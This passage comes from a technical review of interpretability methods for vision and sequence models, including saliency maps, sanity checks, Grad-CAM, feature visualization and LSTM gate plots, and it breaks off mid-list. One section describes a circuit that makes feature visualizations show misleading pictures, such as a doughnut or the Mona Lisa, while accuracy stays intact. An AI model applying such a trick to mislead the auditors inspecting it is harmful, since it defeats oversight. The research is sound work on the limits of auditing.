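With the patch (1, −1), the active filters are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, −1), and guided backpropagation returns (2, −2). It copies any patch because the active filters point, on average, in the patch's direction. In a real random network, the cancellation is imperfect, so the gradient and deconvolution produce noise where the toy case has zeros.

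Max pooling makes deconvolution copy the image much as guided backpropagation does. An inactive filter outputs zero, which is seldom the maximum in a pooling window, so the switches send the returning signal almost entirely to filters that were active. This restores the test for activity that deconvolution leaves out. Nie and colleagues support this step with an approximate argument and experiments, not a theorem. The approximation sometimes fails because pooling can select an inactive filter or pass over an active one, and they suspect that this causes the texture-like artefacts in deconvolution's pictures.

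Convolution matters because each filter has few inputs. Averaging random filters gives a good copy of the image only if there are many filters relative to the number of inputs each one has. A 7×7 filter on a colour image has 147 inputs, while a fully connected unit on a 224×224 colour image has 150,528. In the experiments, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat on a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise on a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even when Nie and colleagues shrank the image to 64×64 and used 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network did not match a convolutional one with 64 filters.

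The components that deconvolution requires produce its convincing pictures even in a network that has learned nothing. The rectifying step stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, the switches put the pieces of the image back where they came from, and the small filters make the copy sharp.

Training does make a limited difference. Random networks reproduce the image in full detail, whereas the filters in a trained VGG-16 block some patches, such as those without edges, and much of the background disappears. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a given layer and left the later layers random. Guided backpropagation filtered out more of the image with each trained convolutional layer. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, loading trained weights into the fully connected layers hardly changed the result, even though a network can't classify anything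 with random weights in its last layers.

This fits the AlexNet episode well. Aliasing is a fault of the first convolutional layers, and the pictures contain information about those layers but very little about how the network then chooses a class.

Some interpretations of the pictures now look doubtful. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) compared guided backpropagation pictures from four networks with error rates from 41.8% (AlexNet) to 23.4% (ResNet-101). The more accurate networks gave more sharply focused pictures, which Grün and colleagues took as a sign that visualization can help explain performance. But the networks also have different convolutional filters, and under Nie and colleagues' analysis, that difference alone could produce the sharper focus.

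### Randomization tests

Adebayo and colleagues turned the same concern into two tests for any explanation method. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones. They did this to Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 stages, starting with the output layer and moving down. At each stage they compared the heatmap with the original. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized the false labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training set. If a method's heatmaps look the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, they can't be showing how images relate to their labels.

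The gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps did not change as the network deteriorated, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no neural network. The tests did not include the original deconvolution method.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the edges in the heatmaps partly to convolution. They show that in a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient there is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the heatmap whatever the filter's weights are.

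Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the weight test in *When Explanations Lie* and found a bug in the earlier code. The bug had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even when the early layers were random, so the claim that the maps never change was too strong. The main finding still held, because randomizing the last layer left the map unchanged even with the bug corrected.

Sixt and colleagues also tested deconvolution directly, and it failed. For 200 images, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity score (SSIM) that equals 1 for identical pictures. The methods that failed, including deconvolution, scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

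Most versions of LRP were among the failures. For the version that sends back only positive contributions, Sixt and colleagues give a proof. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes every signal in the same direction. With the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

at every layer, a signal that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). One that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.496, 0.504) after the same three layers. Two opposite questions have ended up with nearly the same answer. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, this version of LRP gave almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

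The proof doesn't cover deconvolution or guided backpropagation, because their rectifying step makes the backward pass non-linear. For these two, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. They also reject an earlier suggestion that missing ReLU tests and missing pooling switches cause the insensitivity to class. If they are right, adding a missing component could not have fixed this family of methods.

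They suggest the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because nobody knows what the correct heatmap is, which makes it easy to blame a strange one on the network. Standard test images also contain objects of only one class, so a map that highlights the only object in view looks right whichever class it is meant to explain.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the results of the randomization tests depend on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a good method might highlight it for a trained network, and a random network might also respond to it because it is the only thing there. They therefore composed images from two objects, trained one network to classify the first object and another to classify the second, and compared both with a random network. The gradient and guided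 backpropagation each highlighted the object that mattered for the task, and their maps for the random network looked clearly different. Both methods pass this version of the test, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The result weakens the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, but it may not answer Nie and colleagues' argument. Networks trained on different tasks probably learn different convolutional filters, so a method that shows which patches the filters let through would give different pictures. A stricter test keeps the network fixed and changes only the class, and guided backpropagation and deconvolution both failed it.

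In 2023, Binder and colleagues also objected that uninformative heatmaps can easily do well on these tests. They argued that randomizing a network from the top down preserves much of the activity in the lower layers, so even a good explanation should change only to a limited extent.

Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence in a method's favour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing them as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Another kind of test deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrains the network without them, and measures how much accuracy it loses. Sixt and colleagues report that guided backpropagation does as badly on this test as integrated gradients, which averages ordinary gradients, and that both do worse than deleting pixels at random. Failing the original tests is more informative, but only for the kind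 of image on which the method failed.

Other researchers have confirmed the overall pattern. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradient unmodified is sensitive to randomized weights. The verdict also appears in general reference works. The 2023 textbook describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists the randomization tests among the standard ways to evaluate a method.

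### Occlusion, which needs only inputs and outputs

The 2013 paper that introduced deconvolution also contained a much simpler method. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the network's output at each position. Where the probability of the correct class fell sharply, the square was hiding something the network relied on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian next to a ball, covering the dog's face made "Pomeranian" much less probable, and the top answer changed to "tennis ball" when the ball was left visible.

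They also used occlusion to check deconvolution. When the square covered the structure that a projection had shown, the corresponding feature map became much less active. This was good evidence that the projections showed what had excited that feature map, but not that they explained the network's decision. In the paper's photograph of a car, for example, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

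Occlusion treats the network as a black box, so it applies to any image classifier, with or without convolutions. It is slower than deconvolution, which needs one pass up the network and one pass down. A square 32 pixels wide, moved in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel image, has 625 positions, and each needs a separate run of the network. The square can also distort the network's output by adding edges to the image. Grün and colleagues found that the square's colour affected the results, and their software can fill it with random pixel values instead of a single colour.

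### Grad-CAM, which depends on convolution but did better

If dependence on components were enough to end a method's use, Grad-CAM should have declined with deconvolution. It needs feature maps that preserve the layout of the image. As Adebayo and colleagues describe it, the method takes the maps $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer, computes the gradient of the class score $S$ with respect to each, and averages it over the map's $Z$ positions:

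$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{heatmap}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are two maps. The first has a 4 in its top left corner and an average gradient of 0.5, and the second has a 2 in its bottom right corner and an average gradient of −1. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right. The ReLU removes the −2, which counted against the class, so the heatmap shows only the top left corner.

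Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests, but this result depends partly on the choice of similarity measure. On SSIM, it scored as high as guided backpropagation as the network was randomized, whereas a sensitive method's score should fall. Sixt and colleagues also cite work in which a slight change to a network's architecture could make its Grad-CAM heatmaps show almost anything.

It plausibly performs better because it uses the ordinary gradient only in the layers above the last convolution, which determine the class. It doesn't carry the signal down to the pixels, so it has no fine detail to copy. However, its heatmaps have low resolution. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the last maps measure 7 by 7, so only 49 cells cover the whole photograph.

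Guided Grad-CAM supports this reading. It multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap by a guided backpropagation image to get pixel-level detail, and it failed the tests that plain Grad-CAM passed.

### Use on current networks

Grad-CAM is the most visible of these methods in 2026. Researchers also use it on vision transformers, despite the ambiguity that Wall and colleagues found there. LIME and SHAP continue occlusion's approach of changing the input and observing the output, and Sixt and colleagues list all three as the most prominent black-box methods.

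Deconvolution is still used mainly where convolutional networks are. In 2021, Truong and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies a person's sex from EEG recordings of brain activity, trained and tested on data from 1,574 people. The network has ReLUs and four max-pooling layers, so the procedure works as it did in 2013. The result also still depends on the chosen input. Truong and colleagues started from the samples that most strongly activated the output units, and one of these contained large drifts that probably came from eye movements. For the fully connected output layer, they used the gradient.

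The 2026 pathology review lists deconvolution as useful for debugging, although Adebayo and colleagues had argued that a method that fails their tests is unsuitable for that purpose. Both can be right about different faults. A fault in the early convolutional filters, like AlexNet's aliasing, can show up in the pictures deconvolution produces. Those pictures would probably not change if the fault were in the later layers, for example if the network recognized the tissue correctly but produced the wrong output from it.

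Theoretical work on this family of methods also continues. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that randomizing the weights often leaves the pictures nearly identical, but notes that the methods have helped people find spurious correlations. It proposes reading the pictures as the input information a network uses, rather than as scores for how much each pixel mattered.

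## Images of filters and of what excites a unit

"Filter visualization" can mean displaying a network's weights as small pictures or computing an input image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. The second technique is known as activation maximization or feature visualization. Displaying weights works only in the first layer, while activation maximization works in any layer. Activation maximization also needs little from the architecture except gradients, so a missing architectural component can't easily explain any decline in its standing.

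### Printing the weights

The printed picture of a first-layer filter also shows which patch the unit responds to most. If all patches $x$ must have the same length $\rho$ as vectors, the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ is largest when $x$ points in the same direction as the weights $w$:

$$\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} w\cdot x=\rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

If a unit has weights (3, 4), the patch of length 5 that excites it most is (3, 4) itself, which gives a response of 25. The patch (5, 0) has the same length but gives only 15. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues make this point about first layers in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They also report that filters often look like stroke detectors in networks trained on handwritten digits, and like edge detectors in networks trained on natural images.

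Deeper filters have no such picture, because their inputs aren't pixels. One workaround was to add up the first-layer filters, each weighted by its connection to the deeper unit. Erhan and colleagues object that this ignores the non-linear functions between layers. Suppose two first-layer ReLU units have the filters (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and a second-layer unit adds their outputs. It computes

$$\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)=|x_1-x_2|$$

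so it responds to an edge in either direction. But the two filters add up to (0, 0), which is a blank picture.

A vision transformer also has a layer whose weights act directly on pixels. This layer, the patch embedding, multiplies each image patch by a matrix of filters before any attention takes place. For a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels, each filter has 768 weights and could be shown as a small colour image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead displayed the filters' first few principal components, the patterns whose mixtures best reproduce the whole set. These looked like plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch.

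Printing weights as images therefore still worked after the change from convolution to attention, but it was as limited as before. It requires an input that people can look at. Erhan and colleagues state this assumption for all the techniques in their report, and it holds for images but not for the vectors that enter a language model.

### Searching for an image

Erhan and colleagues wanted a picture for units in any layer. They kept the trained weights fixed and adjusted the input instead, looking for

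$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the chosen unit's total input, before its non-linear function. The search has four steps:

1. Start from an image of random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's response with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the response.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the training images, and repeat from step 2 until the response stops rising.

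For a first-layer unit, the search produces the filter itself, up to scale, so it extends the older practice to deeper layers. Erhan and colleagues tried it on deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders, which were densely connected and did not use convolution. They used 28-by-28-pixel images of digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. Searches from nine random starting images usually led to roughly the same picture.

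*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied the search to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In place of a fixed length, it subtracts a penalty for large pixel values from the score $S_c$ of a class $c$:

$$I^*=\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\|I\|^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, an image might have two pixels and a score of $-I_1+I_2$, with $\lambda=0.5$. Starting from (0, 0) and moving by half the gradient each time, the search reaches (−0.5, 0.5), then (−0.75, 0.75), then (−0.875, 0.875), and approaches (−1, 1). Without the penalty, the pixel values would grow in magnitude without limit.

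The search maximizes the class score rather than the class probability, because the probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that probability to 0.99, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class.

### Why the raw results look like noise

A penalty on size is not enough to produce a natural-looking picture. A unit deep in an image network may depend on every pixel, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit has 150,528 inputs, the number in a 224 by 224 colour image, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the response by about 15. If the signs vary from pixel to pixel, the change looks like faint static.

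Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, connect such patterns with adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Nothing in the plain objective favours an image that a person could recognize. Researchers therefore add a second term:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; h(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

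The regularizer $R$ is large for images that look unnatural. One common choice, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the regularizer pushes the search towards the row with a single edge.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly during the search, which suppresses patterns that excite the unit only at exact pixel positions. Some researchers instead restrict the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. The pictures are realistic, but Fel and colleagues warn that nobody can tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

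Researchers explicitly aimed to produce better pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularizers because earlier versions had given less recognizable images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and Schubert (2017) reported that remarkably simple methods could match the best results. Their method searches over the image's frequencies, with extra weight on the low ones, and Fel and colleagues count at least a dozen transformations in it. Google Research (2017) announced the article under the same title and described the results for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also called Inception V1, as a progression from edges to textures, patterns, parts and objects.

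By 2020 researchers were also using the pictures to interpret the weights between units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that studying the connections between neurons could uncover meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. A weight between two deep units means little by itself, but if pictures suggest that one unit responds to wheels and the other to cars, a positive weight between them can be read as "a wheel is evidence for a car". That reading is only as reliable as the labels, so it became important to know whether the pictures described the units correctly.

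### Can people predict a unit's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated one feature map and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method or natural photographs from ImageNet.

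With synthetic references, the ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With natural photographs, they reached 92% and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage for photographs among both experts and laypeople. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65% with synthetic references and 73% with natural ones. Participants did not do significantly better on feature maps chosen for their clear pictures than on randomly chosen ones.

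The synthetic pictures were informative, but less so than photographs that anyone can find by running a data set through the network. The task may have favoured photographs, since the images to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues chose to test on photographs because people want explanations of how networks handle natural images.

Supporters of synthetic pictures also argued that these pictures isolate the feature that causes a unit's response, which this experiment didn't address. If a unit responds to feathers, its most activating photographs will probably show birds, and a person can't tell from them whether the unit is responding to the feathers, the beak or the sky.

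Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each, and asked people which copy would activate the unit more. Someone who knew what caused the unit to respond should be able to tell. The experiment recruited 323 people online, with 50 in each condition, and each person saw only one kind of reference image. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic pictures and between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, which included natural photographs and a mixture of the two. People who saw no reference images still reached 60%.

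The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered reached 63%, so the references added little to what people could guess from the photographs alone. The patches' fixed size and shape meant they could not always cover exactly the feature that mattered, and for most units people scored close to or just above chance, so a modest difference between the methods could have gone unnoticed. The result still counts against the claim that synthetic pictures have a substantial causal advantage, at least for this network and this recipe.

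Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the first kind of task to nine models and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. They left out the first convolutional layers because people can interpret those directly from the filters, so the older practice of viewing filters was still accepted for those layers. Accuracy was around 80% with natural photographs, and lower with synthetic pictures in every model they tested with both.

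They then made the task slightly harder for two of the models, both versions of ResNet-50. Participants judged photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of those with the most extreme activations. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic reference images and also dropped sharply with natural ones, so neither kind gave people a good grasp of how a unit behaves below its extremes.

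### Pictures that a network's builder can choose

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures can be completely wrong while a network works normally. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that uses a classifier $E$ to distinguish photographs ($E=1$) from the images that arise during activation maximization ($E=0$). Let $F$ be a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ one that responds to doughnuts. With a large constant $k$, the circuit computes, in simplified form,

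$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C$$

With $k=100$, $D=2$ and $F=5$, a photograph gives $B=0$ and $C=5$, so the new unit $A$ copies the feather unit. A synthetic image gives $B=2$ and $C=0$, so $A$ copies the doughnut unit. Activation maximization on $A$ therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, although $A$ responds to feathers in every photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced the pictures for the whole last layer in this way, and could make units display the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7% because the classifier made occasional mistakes. A second method, which needed no classifier, added components that stay off for natural images and switch on only at the much higher activations that the search produces. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy.

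The attack requires control over the network, which Geirhos and colleagues say may rarely be plausible. But it matters when outsiders audit a model. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) proposes building feature visualization into testbeds for AI applications. Geirhos and colleagues quote this proposal and conclude that an auditor can't rely on the technique if someone else trained the model.

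They also looked for a similar problem in an unaltered GoogLeNet. Layer by layer, they compared the activations from synthetic pictures with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of one class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures' scores stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthetic cat picture without fur texture or a background might reasonably differ from photographs in the earliest layers. The mismatch is harder to defend in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects.

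Their theoretical argument applies to any architecture. Activation maximization finds the inputs at which a function is highest or lowest, which are weak evidence of its other values. The functions $x$ and $x^{10}$ have the same extremes between $x=0$ and $x=1$, with a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$. At $x=0.8$, however, the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a function's other values from its extremes is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between them. This is a worst-case result. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, so the pictures do carry information about the units of ordinary trained networks, but only experiments can show how much.

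### The defenders' replies

The 2017 article already contained part of this criticism. Geirhos and colleagues quote its warning that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Later work from the same line of research recommended combining the pictures with natural examples. Geirhos and colleagues agree, but note that a network's natural examples can be manipulated too. They still consider the pictures useful for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

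Fel and colleagues offer a different defence, suggesting that the images did badly against photographs because they looked unrealistic and people used them in isolation. Better regularization should help make the images more realistic, and people could use them alongside other methods. Fel and colleagues also admit that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network, and that an informative one may sometimes have to look unnatural. The same kind of human experiment could test whether better images would beat photographs.

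### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

The readable pictures that Ghiasi and colleagues obtained from the feed-forward layers of vision transformers showed that, as in convolutional networks, early layers responded to edges and textures and late layers to whole objects. One unit's picture suggested gravel. In the photograph that activated this unit most strongly, a lizard sat on a pebbly road, and the unit was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard. In CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, they found units for more abstract themes, including one for death.

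In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues rejected Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure, objecting that it adds so much noise at each step that it amounts to a random search. With less noise, the images became unintelligible. The standard method also produced no coherent images for vision transformers, so Zimmermann's group tested these models only with natural photographs. Their comparison therefore can't show whether synthetic images are worse for transformers than for convolutional networks.

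Fel and colleagues traced the failure of the 2017 recipe to high frequencies. An image can be written as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. On a vision transformer, the recipe put far more strength into fine, rapidly varying waves than natural photographs have. Their own method, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural images and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

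$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[h\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and the expectation averages over the random transformations $\tau$. MACO uses only two transformations, cropping and noise. Its noise is at most 0.1 per pixel, while Ghiasi and colleagues drew theirs from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the objection about random search is probably weaker here.

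The 2017 recipe had worked on older networks such as VGG, but it did poorly on newer convolutional networks as well as on vision transformers. Fel and colleagues gave the pictures to other trained classifiers and counted how often these recognized the intended class. For pictures made for a vision transformer, VGG16 recognized the class 50% of the time with MACO and 30% with the 2017 recipe. For pictures made for ResNetV2, a convolutional network, the figures were 90% and 20%.

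In an experiment with 174 people, MACO's pictures helped participants predict which of two partly covered images would activate an output unit more. Pictures made with the 2017 method gave no significant advantage over no pictures. Vision transformers were harder to interpret than the two convolutional networks in the study. But the experiment had no condition with natural photographs, so it doesn't address Borowski and colleagues' main finding.

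Making the pictures look more natural can also make them excite the unit less. On one vision transformer, MACO's images raised the target score to 5.1. Without the transparency mask, cropping and noise, the search reached 11.7, but the images were less plausible. The choice of regularizer therefore partly determines what people see.

Work on these methods continued in 2025 with *VITAL*, which found that most earlier methods, including MACO, gave highly repetitive patterns and struggled on newer architectures, both vision transformers and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. When MACO made pictures from ResNet-50, a classifier not specifically trained on the ImageNet classes put the right class first for only 13% of them, against 69% for real photographs. The rates in Fel and colleagues' own test were far higher, but the classifiers there had learned from ImageNet, so they may share features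 with the networks under study that a more general classifier doesn't use. *VITAL*'s own pictures were clearer, although the method still had difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

Zhu and Cangelosi ran the search on intermediate layers as well as output units, and used it to produce adversarial examples. Other researchers have studied vision transformers without synthetic pictures. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) analysed which concepts each layer represents and found a progression from colours and patterns to objects, in agreement with Ghiasi and colleagues. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. It showed what each feature responded to by displaying the natural image patches that activated it most strongly. Whole images were often uninformative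 in early layers, where a feature might be active in a single patch.

### What the change of architecture can explain

Activation maximization was first used on densely connected networks, then on convolutional networks and later on vision transformers. The method does not require convolution, but its settings depended on the network, and researchers had tuned them mainly for GoogLeNet. This slowed the transfer to transformers and made the early results on them doubtful.

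Training can alter how informative synthetic pictures are even when the architecture stays the same. Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study included two versions of ResNet-50 with the same layers, one trained normally and one trained to resist adversarial changes. The pictures were much more helpful for the resistant version.

Convolutional networks, like transformers, have units that respond to several unrelated things. So although interpreting the method's results may depend on layers that represent concepts separately, this doesn't set transformers apart. Researchers can also apply the search to a combination of units instead of a single one, as Fel and colleagues did for concepts in ResNet-50.

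The evidence better supports the explanation that the method itself was flawed. Borowski and colleagues' experiment appeared in October 2020, the same month as the vision transformer, and it tested the method on GoogLeNet, the network for which researchers had tuned it. The pictures had therefore done worse than ordinary photographs before transformers were established in vision. In 2024 Geirhos and colleagues still called the pictures a widely used tool. They have mainly lost authority as evidence, and a different architecture would not have prevented that.

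## Gates and cell states in LSTMs

Gate plots are the clearest case of procedural dependence. The best evidence that a plotted LSTM cell did what it appeared to do came out in March 2019, when transformers were already overtaking LSTMs in language research. By contrast, critics faulted deconvolution and activation maximization while convolutional networks still led in vision.

### What the gates do to a cell

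At each step, an LSTM computes four weighted sums for every memory cell, using the layer's current input and its hidden state from the previous step. If $a_i$, $a_f$, $a_o$ and $a_g$ are the four sums, the equations that Karpathy and colleagues give for a layer reduce to this for a single cell:

$$i=\sigma(a_i),\quad f=\sigma(a_f),\quad o=\sigma(a_o),\quad g=\tanh(a_g)$$

$$c_t=f\,c_{t-1}+i\,g,\qquad h_t=o\,\tanh(c_t)$$

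The function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1. The cell's content is $c_t$, and its output to other units is $h_t$. The forget gate $f$ multiplies the old content, the input gate $i$ multiplies the proposed new material $g$, and the output gate $o$ multiplies what the cell passes on.

Suppose a cell holds 2, and at the next step $f=0.9$, $i=0.5$, $g=-0.4$ and $o=0.5$. Its new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6, and it outputs 0.5 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.46.

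A gate's value can approach 0 or 1 but never reach either. A weighted sum of 2.2 gives a gate value of 0.90, a sum of 4.6 gives 0.99, and a sum of 6.9 gives 0.999. These values look almost the same on a colour scale, but they strongly affect how long a cell can store something.

### Cells for line length, quotation marks and brackets

Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training produces a usable memory. A person can easily set weights by hand so that a cell tracks whether the text is inside a quotation, but as far as they knew, nobody had found such a cell in a network trained on real data. They trained networks on about 3.3 million characters of *War and Peace*, which is almost entirely plain prose, and 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel code, which is strictly structured by brackets and indentation.

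In the coloured passages, one cell had a high value at the start of each line that fell with every character until the line ended. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, the parentheses after an "if", or comments and strings. Another became more active as the code was indented more deeply.

The quotation cell reliably tracked a quotation of about 230 characters. The network could not have learned this directly, because Karpathy and colleagues computed gradients over only 100 characters at a time. They suggest that such cells first develop on shorter patterns and then generalize to longer ones. This is plausible, since a cell that switches on at the opening mark and holds its value until the closing mark doesn't need training on quotations of every length.

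The network's predictions also suggested a long memory. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. On closing braces in the kernel code, the LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew at distances of up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. The LSTM must have been using information from more than 20 characters back, as the readable cells would suggest. But Karpathy and colleagues tested the network as a whole and did not switch off any cells, so they couldn't tell whether its predictions depended on the cells in their pictures.

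They also chose the pictures by eye. Their best LSTM for *War and Peace* has 1,536 cells in three layers of 512, so a few may match a familiar pattern in a short passage by chance. Counting how often the quotation cell was on outside quotations or off inside them would have shown whether its match was due to chance, but the evidence for individual cells consisted of coloured passages.

Karpathy estimated that about 5% of the cells in such models had learned something interesting and interpretable. At that rate, a layer of 512 cells has about 26 of these, and the pictures don't explain the other 486.

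### How long a saturated gate remembers

To describe all the gates at once, Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They measured the fraction of time each gate spent in each state on the test text, then plotted the gate as a dot with those two fractions as its coordinates.

Many forget gates were often right-saturated. Several were almost always right-saturated, and Karpathy and colleagues described their cells as nearly perfect integrators, meaning that the cells add up their inputs and lose almost nothing. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no cell ignored its past altogether. No output gate stayed open or closed throughout.

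The first layer's gates were between the two cut-offs most of the time, whereas the gates in higher layers were usually close to 0 or 1. Karpathy and colleagues found this pattern in all their models and wrote that they struggled to explain it. The first layer of a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler network with two gates per unit, behaved similarly and seemed to make little use of its previous state.

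Calling a gate right-saturated says less about memory than it seems to. If the forget gate stays at $f$ and nothing new enters the cell, a fraction $f^n$ of the stored value is left after $n$ steps, and half of it is left after

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln f}$$

steps. The table applies this to four gate values, with 230 characters as the length of the long quotation.

| Forget gate | Steps until half is left | Left after 230 steps | Right-saturated? |
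|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | less than a billionth | on the cut-off |
| 0.95 | about 14 | less than a thousandth of 1% | yes |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 10% | yes |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 79% | yes |

A forget gate that always stayed at 0.95 would appear at the same point on a saturation plot as one that always stayed at 0.999. At 0.95, the cell would lose half its content within a short phrase, while at 0.999 it would keep most of it for a paragraph.

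A cell can also hold a value for a long time with a lower forget gate if the network keeps replacing what is lost. With $f=0.9$ and a content of 1, the cell loses 0.1 at each step, and if $i\,g=0.1$, the content stays at 1. This is possible because the cell's own output feeds into its next update. A saturation plot for forget gates therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper limit on how long a cell retains a value.

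The plot also leaves out timing. A forget gate can be above 0.9 for 95% of the text by dropping to zero once every 20 characters, or by staying high for 1,900 characters and then low for 100. Both gates would have the same dot, although the first erases its cell's content every 20 characters. The plot does not show what a cell stores or whether anything later in the network uses it.

These limits come from the summary statistic, and a finer one could remove some of them. For example, anyone with the gate values can convert them into half-lives. The equations also guarantee that the forget gate sets how much of the cell's old content is kept for the next step. This gives gate analysis a sounder basis than guided backpropagation, where much of the pictures' appeal came from the backward rule itself.

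### Patterns over many cells

Because few cells were readable on their own, *LSTMVis* let people search for patterns over many cells at once. It found that single cells with a clear meaning were rare in text, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas, but more common in data with a more regular structure. For example, in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, some cells switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved.

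A search with the tool has three steps:

1. The user selects a stretch of text and sets a threshold $\ell$.
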